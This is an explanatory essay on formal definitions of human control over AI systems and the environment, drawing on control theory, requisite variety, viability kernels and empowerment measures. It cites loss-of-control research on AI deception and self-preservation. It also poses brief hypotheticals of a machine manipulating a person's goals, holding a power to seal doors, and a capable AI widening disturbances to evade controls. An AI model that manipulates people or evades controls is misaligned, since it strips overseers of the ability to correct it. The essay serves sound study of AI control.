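# Formal Definitions of Control, and What It Would Mean for Humans to Keep Control as AI Advances

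## What is to be defined, and the tools for defining it

Control has no agreed mathematical definition, although researchers, companies and governments discuss how people might lose it as artificial intelligence (AI) systems become more capable. The European Union has a code of practice for companies that build general-purpose AI, which names four systemic risks, and losing control is among them. Proposed definitions come from control engineering, information theory, reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error) and the philosophy of freedom. They measure different things, and applying two of them to the same situation can give opposite answers.

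### Two things called control

People use the word "control" for two abilities. Control of an AI system is the ability to direct, correct or stop a particular AI. Control over the environment is the ability to make the world turn out one way rather than another, according to one's goals. "Environment" here includes anything a person might care about, from the food supply to the law.

Writers on loss of control mostly focus on the AI system. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of behaviour such as deception and self-preservation. They counted control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, and excluded cases in which people hand over decisions and oversight lapses.

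Their definition draws on Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe spot. Under aligned control, the AI works out that the passenger probably needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the car stops at a gym without being told to, because the AI believes a workout would do the passenger good. The AI decides more in each successive case, and Yampolskiy considers it to be in control in the last one.

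Either ability can exist without the other. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses a cup of coffee to explain how an economy can serve people who do not direct it. A customer can reliably buy coffee because many farmers, hauliers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply it, even though she commands none of them. If AI systems ran every farm and truck, she could not instruct, correct or stop any of those systems, but she would still decide what she drinks as long as she had money and the sellers wanted it. She would control that part of her environment without controlling any AI.

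In the next case, she has an AI assistant that does exactly what she says and shuts down on request, but cheap AI labour has made her own work worthless and she can no longer afford coffee. She has complete control of the AI system but less control over the environment than before. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen to whole societies, with each AI following its local instructions while the economy, culture and the state stop responding to what people want. Economists may doubt that forecast, but the distinction between the two kinds of control requires only that such a world be possible.

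### Setting and getting goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length tend not to establish what control is, or what exactly people would be losing. Earlier work supports this complaint. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had already noted the lack of an actionable definition, but they responded by grading losses of control by severity and persistence, which leaves control itself undefined. Yampolskiy collected dozens of published statements of the problem to formalise it, but ended with the question of how humanity can "remain safely in control" while benefiting from a superior intelligence, which uses the very word that needs defining. The "predict or steer" test of Uuk and colleagues is more informative, though prediction is a poor sign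 of control, since astronomers can predict eclipses to the second but cannot move them.

Chin and colleagues propose that control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or "set and get goals" for short. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. "Plausibly" rules out travelling faster than light, and "reliably" rules out winning the lottery without cheating. The goal must also not be "a foregone conclusion". A person who wants the sun to rise tomorrow does not control the sunrise, because it will happen whatever anyone does.

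On this account, being in control has four requirements. First, whoever is in control (a person, a company, even a loose community such as the field of mathematics) must be able to set goals and replace them when they fail. Second, the means of pursuing those goals must include a working control loop of sensing conditions, deciding what to do, intervening, and sensing again. Third, the available responses must be varied enough to cope with disturbances, a condition cyberneticists call requisite variety. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it. Fourth, if the means include parts with their own goals, those goals must fit the larger one. A delivery company needs drivers who aim to arrive on time, but it doesn't matter whether they also want to learn the guitar.

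One advantage of this approach is that it covers cases where people lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence. The courts' old ways of responding no longer suffice, even though no AI has taken over the courts.

Chin and colleagues express their definition as a function f(g, s), which takes a goal g and a system s for pursuing it and returns yes or no. Someone is in control of goal g if they have available a system s for which f(g, s) = yes. This notation doesn't make the verbal definition more precise. What counts as "plausible" and "reliable" depends on the context and on whoever sets the goal, so two people can reach different answers for the same g and s, and the formula provides no way to decide between them. Chin and colleagues also insist that control is a matter of degree, which a yes-or-no function cannot easily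 express. They leave to further work the case in which other agents in the environment react to the person's actions, which is the usual case when a capable AI is present.

### What mathematics would add

The clearest benefit of defining control as a quantity, or at least as a ranking of situations, is that we could tell whether someone's control has increased or decreased. A patient whose doctor switches to an AI adviser may want to know whether she now has more or less say over her treatment. She can't learn this from a yes-or-no definition if it counts her as in control both before and after the switch.

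A quantity, unlike an English phrase, can also serve as a design target. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) constructs a formula for the power of the humans affected by an AI, and then a rule of behaviour by which the AI tends to steer towards states where the formula has a higher value. The choice of formula then matters more, because an AI that pursues a number may sacrifice whatever the number leaves out.

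Proving claims about control also requires a fixed meaning for the word. Yampolskiy argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and observes that nobody has published a rigorous argument that they can. Measurement needs a definition too. Kulveit and colleagues want to estimate how much influence humans have lost, and suggest tracking the share of economic output due to AI, or the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Both are sensible things to count, but without a definition it is hard to say whether a rise in either goes with less human control or more, since people might be using the AI to get what they want.

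A formal definition can be exact and still capture the wrong thing, so it helps to test each one on cases where people already have a view.

### States, actions and a second agent

Many of the candidate definitions use, or can be written in, a framework called the Markov decision process, which grew out of operations research in the 1950s. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the framework's components as states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor.

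A state is how the world is at a given moment. In chess, it includes the position of the pieces and whose turn it is. An action is something the agent can do in that state. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the world moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include any part of the past that still matters. Sometimes the agent sees only part of the state, as a card player does.

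A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it as a probability distribution over actions for each state, so the agent's choice in a given state can be fixed or random.

A reward is a number attached to a transition, and it encodes what somebody regards as good. Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. The smaller γ is, the less weight the agent gives to distant rewards relative to immediate ones. The value of a policy from a given state is the expected total discounted reward for an agent that starts there and follows the policy, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

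This framework can represent goals without rewards. A goal is a set of states that satisfy what someone wants, such as all the states in which the kettle is full. Heitzig and Potham's model represents goals this way. No one in it receives external rewards, and each human has many possible goals and a policy that depends on which goal they hold.

Their model also has a second agent, the AI, acting in the same world. The next state now depends on two actions, the human's h and the machine's m, so the transition probability becomes P(s′ | s, h, m). Suppose the two act at the same moment and the machine follows a fixed policy π. Then the person in effect faces a world with the transition probabilities

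P(s′ | s, h) = Σₘ π(m | s) · P(s′ | s, h, m).

The probability of reaching s′ is a sum over the actions the AI might take, where each term is the probability that the AI takes the action multiplied by the probability that s′ then follows. The first probability is given by the AI's policy, π, and the second depends on how the physical world works. Under a different policy, the same action by the same person can lead to a different state. A change in the AI's policy can therefore increase or reduce a person's control over the environment even if her own abilities stay the same.

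The formula covers a machine with a fixed policy. If the machine learns from the person, the state has to include what the machine has learned. If each side plans around the other's plans, this is a game theory problem.

### Six machines and four doors

A very small world is enough to pull the definitions apart. A person faces four closed doors, each leading to a different room, and a panel of four buttons numbered to match. She wants to enter one of the rooms. She presses a button, the state of the world now includes that press, and a machine that runs the doors acts next. The person, the panel and the rooms are the same in every case, but the machine differs:

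1. The obedient machine opens the room she asks for.
2. The blocked machine opens room 1 whatever she presses.
3. The scrambled machine opens a wrong room by a fixed rule that she does not know. Button 1 opens room 2, button 2 opens room 3, button 3 opens room 4, and button 4 opens room 1.
4. The guessing machine ignores the buttons and opens the room she wants, which it has worked out correctly by other means.
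5. The persuading machine obeys her, after talking her into wanting room 1.
6. The revocable machine obeys her, but could seal every door at will.

Suppose she wants room 1 and presses button 1. Room 1 opens in every case except the scrambled one, and a camera pointed at the doors would record the same scene in all five. These five cases differ in what would have happened if she had pressed a different button or wanted a different room, or in what the machine did beforehand and could do next. A definition of control therefore has to account for events that never occur.

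She controls which room opens with the obedient machine but not with the blocked one, even when she happens to want room 1 and gets her wish. The philosopher Pettit (2001) makes a similar point about freedom in *Capability and Freedom*, where he defends the economist Amartya Sen. Pettit holds that a person's preference must decide the outcome whatever that preference is. Otherwise a prisoner could become free just by coming to like prison. The argument also applies to control, because wanting room 1 does not make the buttons work.

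With the scrambled machine, she wants room 3, presses button 3 and gets room 4, so she lacks control on her first attempt. Yet the button she presses fully determines which room opens, and every room has a button. A friend who knew the rule could open any room she wanted, and so could she after a few trials, if the doors allow more than one try. It seems natural to say that she has influence but not yet control, because she doesn't know the rule.

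People disagree about whether the woman has control in the case of the guessing machine. She always gets the room she wants, and would have got a different one if she had wanted it, but she does nothing to bring this about, and the panel has no effect. Sen and Pettit describe two positions. On the narrower view, an outcome is up to a person only if she makes the choice that settles it. On the broader view, which both of them favour, it is enough that her preference settles it, even when others do the acting. Sen gives the example of doctors who withhold a treatment from an unconscious patient because she would have refused it, although they think this lowers her chances of recovery. He thinks their decision serves her liberty well.

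Pettit adds that the patient must get what she prefers because she prefers it, and that this link must be robust rather than lucky. One way to secure it is an arrangement she would revise if it stopped giving her what she prefers. The guessing machine does not allow such revision, because pressing buttons would not help if it began to guess wrong. A person who accepts the broader view might therefore still hesitate over this case.

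The definition from Chin and colleagues does not settle the dispute either. They treat any goal that a person reliably achieves through inaction as a foregone conclusion, which counts against her being in control. But they require only that "someone or something" act to achieve the goal, so the means can be something other than the person. If the machine counts as her means, she sets a goal and achieves it, which counts toward her being in control. The disagreement is about whether a person must act to be in control or whether it is enough that her wishes determine the outcome, and more facts about the doors would not resolve it.

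With the persuading machine, everything works once she reaches for the panel, but the machine has already influenced her choice of goal. Most people would say that she has lost something. However, a friend who honestly recommends room 1 also changes what she wants, and distinguishing manipulation from advice is a separate problem. The case is also hard to fit into the framework, because a model that takes her wish as a fixed input leaves out the persuasion. To represent it, the state has to include what she wants.

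The revocable machine never does anything the obedient one would not do. She gets into every room she asks for, and someone who cares only about which doors open today could call her control complete. Pettit would disagree, because on his account a preference that prevails only by another's favour is compatible with "total subjugation", since the person depends on having a kindly master or on escaping notice. Intuitively, she has control for now but holds it insecurely. How much that insecurity should count depends partly on how likely the machine is to seal the doors, and partly on whether its mere power to do so is already a loss.

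## Control in engineering: reaching a state and staying within limits

Control engineers have used exact definitions of control since the mid-twentieth century because they want to know, before they build an aircraft or a chemical plant, whether it can be controlled. They distinguish between bringing a system to a chosen state and keeping it within acceptable limits, and a system can allow either without the other.

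### Reaching a state

A state is reachable from a starting state if some sequence of actions, which engineers call inputs, takes the system there in finite time. The reachable set contains all such states, and a system is controllable if every state is reachable from every other.

For linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the input, a short calculation settles whether the system is controllable. Engineers write such a system as

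x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t),

where x is a list of numbers describing the state, u is the input, the matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the input acts on it. Starting from x = 0, the state after one step is B·u(0), and after two steps it is AB·u(0) + B·u(1). Each further step brings in another column: A²B, A³B and so on. Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman showed that a system with n state variables is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. This means that n of its columns are independent, so that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

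A cart on a frictionless track has two state variables, position and speed, and one input, a push. At each step the position grows by the speed and the speed grows by the push. Written row by row, A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and B = (0, 1), which gives AB = (1, 1). The columns (0, 1) and (1, 1) are not multiples of each other, so the rank is 2 and the cart is controllable. To move it from rest at position 0 to rest at position 10, someone can push with +10 and then −10. After the first step the cart is still at 0 but has speed 10, and after the second it is at 10 with speed 0. One input is enough to control both variables because the push changes the speed, which then changes the position.

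Now take two unconnected water tanks and an operator who can add or remove water only in the first. Left alone, both levels stay as they are, so A = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. The operator directly changes only the first level, so B = (1, 0). That change never affects the second tank, so AB = (1, 0) as well. The two columns are the same, so the rank is 1 and the system is not controllable.

The test gives only a yes or no, which can mislead. Suppose a thin pipe carries a thousandth of the first tank's water into the second at each step. The rank is now 2, so the tanks count as controllable. But to raise the second tank from 0 to 1 in two steps and leave the first one empty, the operator would have to pour 1,000 units into the first tank and then remove 999, which no real tap can do. When inputs have limits, engineers must work out the reachable set itself.

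Engineers may also care about the route. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) studies the reach-avoid set, the states from which some policy takes the system to a target in a finite time without ever entering a set of failure states. For a surgical robot, the target might be a tumour, and the failure states might include cutting through an artery.

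### Staying within limits

The controllable cart can reach position 10 with speed 3, but it cannot stay there, because one step later it will be at 13 no matter how it is pushed. For a fish stock or a food supply, staying within limits usually matters more than hitting an exact value.

Jean-Pierre Aubin developed a theory of staying within limits in *Viability Theory* (1991). *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues, 2009) gives a version for systems that move in steps. Let f(x, u) be the state that follows state x under action u, and let D be the set of acceptable combinations of state and action. The viability kernel is the set of starting states x(0) for which there are actions u(0), u(1), u(2), … such that x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) and (x(t), u(t)) is in D at every step, forever.

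One way to find the kernel is to start with all the acceptable states and remove those from which every acceptable action leads outside the set. This may leave other states with no acceptable action that stays inside the set, so the process repeats. If a round removes nothing, the remaining states are the kernel.

Ocaña Anaya and colleagues applied this to hake and anchovy off Peru, where hake eat anchovy and people catch both. A state was acceptable if each stock was above a minimum level and allowed a minimum catch. Some acceptable states lie outside the kernel because there are enough fish this year, but even the minimum catch would leave too few next year. They proved that one round of elimination is enough if neither stock would shrink when both are at their minimum levels and people take only the minimum catches.

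This fishery model has no disturbances (influences the controller does not choose). *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) uses an older definition that includes them. A set of states is robust control invariant if some rule for choosing actions keeps the system in the set forever, from any starting state in the set and under any disturbances within a given range. The controller knows the current state but not the coming disturbance. The largest such set within the limits is the viability kernel for a system with disturbances.

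Control can depend heavily on the size of the disturbances. For example, a tank's level must stay between 0 and 10. At each step, 0 to 2 units flow in, and the operator decides how much to drain before she knows the inflow.

Suppose she can drain at most 1 per step. If the inflow is always 2, the level rises by at least 1 per step whatever she does, so a tank that starts at 4 overflows by the seventh step. Elimination extends this result to every level. She can guarantee one safe step from any level up to 9, two from any level up to 8, and so on, up to nine from any level up to 1. She cannot guarantee ten steps from any level, so the kernel is empty. If the inflow averages 1, she can drain as much as comes in on average and might keep the tank from overflowing for a long time, but no level is safe forever against the worst case.

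If she can drain 2 units, the kernel contains every level from 0 to 10. When the level is 8 or below, she can leave the drain shut, and the level cannot rise past 10. When it is above 8, she can drain 2 units, and the level cannot end higher than it began.

This example illustrates two general results. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) states that giving the controller more actions, or narrowing the range of disturbances, never makes a safe set unsafe. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) proves that, in the linear systems it studies, disturbances can force a failure within a finite number of steps from any state outside the largest invariant set, whatever the controller does.

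Even with the larger drain, the operator cannot raise the level from 3 to 7 if no water flows in. She can keep the tank safe forever without being able to choose its level. A definition of human control based on the viability kernel would have the same weakness if its limits covered only survival and comfort, since people could stay fed and healthy forever with no say over anything else. To avoid this, the limits would have to include people's ability to choose.

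### Having enough responses

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) he stated a limit on what any regulator can do, which he called the law of requisite variety.

Ashby presents the law of requisite variety as a game played on a table with r rows and c columns. A disturbance determines the row. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. Suppose that no outcome appears twice in the same column. A regulator that gives the same response to two disturbances then gets two different outcomes, so to hold the outcome constant it must use a different column for each row. It can therefore produce the same outcome for at most c rows, which means that at least r/c different outcomes can occur, whatever strategy it follows.

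Ashby also gives the law in logarithms. If V_D, V_R and V_O are the logarithms of the number of disturbances, responses and outcomes, then

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

To apply this to the tank, suppose the inflow is always 0, 1 or 2, and the operator, who wants to keep the level constant, sees it before she acts. If she can drain 0 or 1, she has two responses to three disturbances, so there must be at least 3/2 outcomes, which rounds up to two. Her best strategy is to drain nothing when nothing flows in and 1 otherwise, which leaves the level either unchanged or 1 higher. If she can drain 0, 1 or 2, the minimum falls to 3/3 = 1, which she achieves by draining exactly what flowed in.

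Enough variety does not guarantee success, because the law concerns only the number of responses, not their strength. An operator who can drain 0, 0.1 or 0.2 also has three responses, but they are too weak to hold the level. Chin and colleagues used a broader notion of requisite variety as one of their four requirements for control. It includes physical power, how often a system can intervene, and whether its decision-making would use the power it has.

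A regulator also does not always need as many responses as there are disturbances. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which proposes cybernetics as a foundation for the study of AI agents, concludes from the law that a regulator with fewer states than its environment cannot neutralise every disturbance. This is too strong if the environment absorbs some disturbances by itself. In Ashby's treatment of such cases, the minimum for V_O falls by log k if each outcome can appear k times in a column. Heylighen and Joslyn's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, gives the example of a bacterium, which finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment although it can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements. The tank also has a buffer. If the operator cares only that the level stays between 0 and 10, then starting from 5 she can ignore a single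 inflow of any size, but several large inflows would use up the buffer.

Some writers have used the law to argue that people could never control an AI more complex than themselves. Ashby applied it to dictators, and concluded that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power". But he also distinguished regulation from control, which complicates such arguments. A controller sets a target, and a regulator obeys it and deals with the disturbances. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control over the outcome without responding to any disturbance herself. The person in front of the four doors needs only enough buttons to choose among four rooms, even if the door mechanism can jam in a thousand ways and the machine needs a thousand responses. The difficulty is then ensuring that the machine really pursues the target she sets.

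### Control theory applied to AI models

The position paper *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Perrier says that much existing work consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise or compare, and that there is no common account of where in an AI system each safeguard acts or how the safeguards affect one another. To provide such an account, Perrier proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, which runs from physical hardware through training and behaviour to society.

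Perrier illustrates the approach with a small two-layer model. In the first layer, each training update changes the AI's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, with some random noise. In the second, a single score for that behaviour, such as its toxicity, is a weighted sum of the parameters plus more noise. The trainer tries to keep the score near a target. This model would pass Kalman's test easily, because the trainer can push every parameter in any direction. But it takes the hard part of alignment as given, namely a score that captures what people want and known weights linking that score to the parameters. The example shows how much engineers must know before their methods yield guarantees, though Perrier does not present it as realistic.

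Other researchers have measured what users can get real models to do. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) treat a conversation with a generative model (a program that produces text or images) as a control system, in which the prompts are the inputs and the model's replies are the states. A separate program measures some property of each reply. A value of that property is reachable from a given opening if some sequence of prompts produces it, and the controllable set contains the values reachable from all or nearly all openings. They estimate these sets by sampling conversations, and prove how many samples are enough for a chosen level of confidence.

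In one experiment, three small language models had to write stories with a given level of formality, from 0 to 1. After each story, the model received feedback on whether it was too formal or too informal. With a plain request, none was fully controllable within five turns. When the first prompt included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached a coverage of 1.0, which means that from at least 90% of openings they could reach the whole range of formality, to within a tolerance. SmolLM3-3B still fell short. The models also tended to overshoot, even though the feedback included both the requested score and their last story's score.

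Cheng and colleagues distinguish coverage from calibration, which is how closely the output matches the request. Qwen3-4B had a median error of 0.09. Gemma3-4B had the same coverage but followed requests less closely. In a separate test without examples, coverage rose steadily with size across Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters. The largest still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, while random replies would be expected to miss by about 0.33. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the numbers apply only to this task and these prompts.

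The review *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes a theoretical bound for self-attention layers, a main component of language models. Under this bound, the set of unreachable outputs shrinks as the user's part of the prompt gets longer.

All of this work concerns control of an AI system, not control over the environment.

### What does not carry over to humanity and AI

The theories in this section cover systems with a single controller, or at least a single source of inputs. If two people push the cart, their combined force can take it anywhere, so the pair passes Kalman's test. But if one wants it at 10 and the other at −10, each can cancel the other's pushes, and it is possible that neither gets what they want. Humanity consists of billions of people, whose aims can conflict in the same way.

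Engineers also start from a given target. Ocaña Anaya and colleagues' method takes the minimum stocks and catches as given, and the mathematics is the same whether a fisher, a conservationist or an AI chose them. Chin and colleagues include goal-setting in their definition of control partly for this reason. They add that engineering definitions depend on physical interventions, whereas a schoolteacher or a political party can be in control without intervening physically.

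Another assumption is that the controller has a good model of the system. The method of Tabbara and colleagues requires knowing the system's equations in advance, and they tested it on systems with no more than five state variables. An economy has far more, and nobody knows its equations. Cheng and colleagues avoid this requirement by sampling, but their guarantees no longer hold if the prompts, the openings or the measuring program change. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) are optimistic about using feedback to steer generative models while they run, but they describe the world a deployed model interacts with as unknown and only partly observed. The spread of AI may also change how that world works, so an earlier model of the economy would no longer apply.

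Finally, ordinary disturbances such as rain do not plan. The robust version of the viability kernel covers an opponent who acts strategically within the assumed range of disturbances, because it allows for the worst sequence in that range. But it also assumes that the range stays fixed, and a capable AI with other aims might respond to stronger controls by widening it.

### Counting reachable rooms

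Reachability gives each of the six door cases a simple score: the number of rooms that the person could enter by pressing some button.

| Machine | Reachable rooms |
|---|---|
| Obedient | 4 |
| Blocked | 1 |
| Scrambled | 4 |
| Guessing | 1, or 4 if her wish counts as an input |
| Persuading | 4 |
| Revocable | 4, or 0 if the machine may seal the doors first |

The obedient and blocked machines get the scores they should. If only her button presses count as inputs, the guessing machine gets the same score as the blocked one, because every button leads to the same room when her wish is held fixed. If her wish also counts as an input, the guessing machine gets the same score as the obedient one. The persuading machine scores 4 because all the buttons work, and the score does not depend on how she came to want room 1.

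For the revocable machine, the viability kernel is more informative. Suppose the limits require that at least one door can still open. The kernel is empty if sealing the doors counts as a possible disturbance, and otherwise it contains every state in which the doors are unsealed. The engineer therefore has to decide beforehand what the machine might do, which was the point in dispute.

The scrambled machine fully satisfies the definition of reachability, although it never opens the room the woman requests. In Cheng and colleagues' terms, its coverage is perfect, at four rooms out of four, but its calibration is terrible. This happens because the definition asks only for "some sequence of actions", so a suitable button has to exist, but she doesn't have to know which one it is. That does little harm in engineering, where the controller is supposed to know the model, but the woman at the panel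 does not know the rule. A stricter test would require a button that opens the room she wants under every rule she considers possible. If she thinks the machine may be either obedient or scrambled, no button passes that test for any room.

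## How much an agent could do: empowerment and average attainable value

Counting reachable rooms works badly when the doors are unreliable, because a room whose button works once in a thousand tries counts as much as one whose button works nine times in ten. Two other measures take chance into account. Empowerment, from information theory, is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into later states. POWER, from reinforcement learning, is the value an agent could attain by acting optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions.

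### Influence in bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Finding out which of four equally likely rooms someone entered takes two such questions, so it is worth 2 bits. If some outcomes are likelier than others, there is less to find out. The general measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H(S) = −Σ p(s) · log₂ p(s),

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and about 0.469 bits for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

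Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and a later state S, it is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S | A) is the average uncertainty about the state for someone who knows the action. Suppose a panel has two buttons and two doors, a person presses each button half the time, and the matching door opens 90% of the time. An observer who missed the press has 1 bit of uncertainty about which door opened. One who saw it has 0.469 bits, so the mutual information is 0.531 bits. If the panel ignored the buttons, it would be 0. If the panel opened the wrong door 90% of the time, it would again be 0.531, because the press would predict the door equally well.

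The result also depends on how she uses the panel. If she only presses button 1, the mutual information is 0 even when both buttons work perfectly, because her presses never vary. To measure what her actions could do, we take the highest mutual information that any pattern of presses would produce, which is called the channel capacity. In telecommunications, it is the highest rate at which a noisy line can carry messages reliably.

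Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005 to treat the world as such a line, with an agent's actions at one end and later states at the other. The agent's empowerment in state s over n steps is

Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s),

where the maximum is over all probability distributions from which the agent could draw a sequence of n actions. This version is called open-loop because the agent settles the whole sequence before the first step.

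Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use a corkscrew as an example to motivate the measure. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. The measure is meant to capture this preparedness without reference to any particular task, and to apply equally to a bacterium in a sugar solution and a person with a bank account. It counts only influence that the agent can perceive, so the later state in the formula is what the agent's sensors register. An agent with zero empowerment has no perceptible influence on the world, which Salge and colleagues regard as equivalent to death.

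When each action always leads to the same outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. The woman facing four doors therefore has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment with the obedient, scrambled, persuading and revocable machines, and log₂ 1 = 0 bits with the blocked and guessing machines. If the revocable machine had a 10% chance of sealing the doors before she pressed, she would have 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 bits.

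Empowerment thus fits the view that control requires action. The guessing machine gives the woman every room she wants, but her empowerment is zero because her buttons do nothing. The scrambled machine gives her maximum empowerment, for the same reason that a usually wrong panel carries as much information as a usually right one.

### What an agent could do, believes it can do, and can do

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, worked out empowerment for a small maze. An agent can go left, go right or visit a cue. One side, chosen at random, has cheese and the other gives an electric shock, and the cue shows which is which. An agent that enters either side is trapped there and keeps getting whatever it found.

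At the start, going left and going right offer the same even chance of cheese or shock, so to the agent they amount to one action. If the agent chose each of its three actions a third of the time, the mutual information would be 0.918 bits. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the standard way to find the maximum, repeatedly raises the probability of actions whose outcomes differ most from the average outcome until further changes make no difference. In this maze, one round raises the probability of visiting the cue from a third to a half, which gives the maximum of 1 bit. Once the agent has seen the cue, its three actions lead to three different observations, so its empowerment rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, whereas in a trap its empowerment is 0 bits.

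The cue changes only what the agent knows, so Wilson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of empowerment. Objective empowerment uses the true probabilities of each outcome to measure what an agent could influence in principle. Subjective empowerment uses the agent's beliefs about those probabilities to measure what it believes it can influence.

Objective and subjective empowerment can differ at the panel. With the scrambled machine, the woman's objective empowerment is 2 bits. If she thinks the machine is equally likely to be obedient or scrambled, she expects button 1 to open room 1 or 2, and button 3 to open room 3 or 4. She can choose a pair of rooms but not a particular room, so her subjective empowerment is 1 bit. If she trusts the labels, her subjective empowerment is 2 bits, the same as her objective empowerment, even though everything she believes about the buttons is false. Equal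 values therefore do not show that a person can get what she wants.

Wilson and colleagues would like a third quantity, "true empowerment", for what an agent can actually do given its mistakes and preferences, but they have no workable definition of it. Preferences matter because they narrow what an agent will choose. In an example they credit to Polani, a footballer could send the ball almost anywhere, but in front of an open goal she would take only one option. But if empowerment counts only the actions an agent would take, an agent in the maze that always wants cheese always has an empowerment of 0, because it will always visit the cue first, even though it is doing everything right.

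Another refinement allows for agents that respond to events. Suppose a panel with two buttons is rewired at random before each use, and a lamp briefly shows whether the labels are correct or reversed. A person who must choose her button before seeing the lamp opens each door half the time whatever she chooses, so the open-loop formula gives 0 bits. If she can look first, she can open either door at will. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use a closed-loop form that covers this case. Each action may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the formula adds up the information that the actions carry into each new state:

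E(s) = max Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁).

This gives 1 bit for the panel with the lamp. The closed-loop form also measures influence over the whole course of events, while the original formula measures only influence over the final state, so the closed-loop value is never lower than the original.

### Assistants that try to empower people

An assistant that does not know what a person wants can still try to keep her influence high. In 2017, Salge and Polani suggested replacing Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics with three rules based on empowerment, one of which was to keep the human's empowerment high. Du and colleagues added human empowerment to an assistant's reward in 2020, using the diversity of the final states the person could reach as a stand-in for channel capacity. In 2024, Myers and colleagues scaled the approach up with an assistant that learns to maximise the influence of a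 person's actions on future states without working out what rewards she is after.

There is some evidence that rewarding an agent for increasing human empowerment pushes it towards helping people. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments in which agents that minimised a human player's empowerment behaved like adversaries, while agents that maximised it were helpful. But an assistant that maximises people's influence may give them influence over the wrong things.

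Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with an example. A person stands in a hall with four rooms and wants to enter one of them. Beside her are seven on-off switches that affect nothing but themselves. At each of three steps, she can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait. The assistant can either enable the switches and block the rooms, or enable the rooms and freeze the switches.

With the switches enabled, she has eight distinguishable options at each step, seven flips and doing nothing. Three steps give 8³ = 512 possible histories, so her empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. With the rooms enabled, she can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or never enter one. That gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, so her empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would therefore give her the switches, even though she could then never enter a room.

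The original formula, which depends only on the final state, gives the same ranking, so the closed-loop formula is not the cause. In three steps she can flip any set of up to three switches, which gives 64 possible final arrangements of the board, or 6 bits. With the rooms enabled, she can end up in any of five places, or 2.3 bits. With more switches or more steps, the gap between the closed-loop scores grows without limit.

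The switches could matter to a person whose goals we don't know, so it is fair to give them some weight. But most real environments contain far more details that nobody cares about than details that matter to someone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of a room, where we care whether it is clean but not where each speck of dust is. An assistant could raise a person's empowerment enormously by giving her control over the position of each speck, even if she doesn't care where the dust is.

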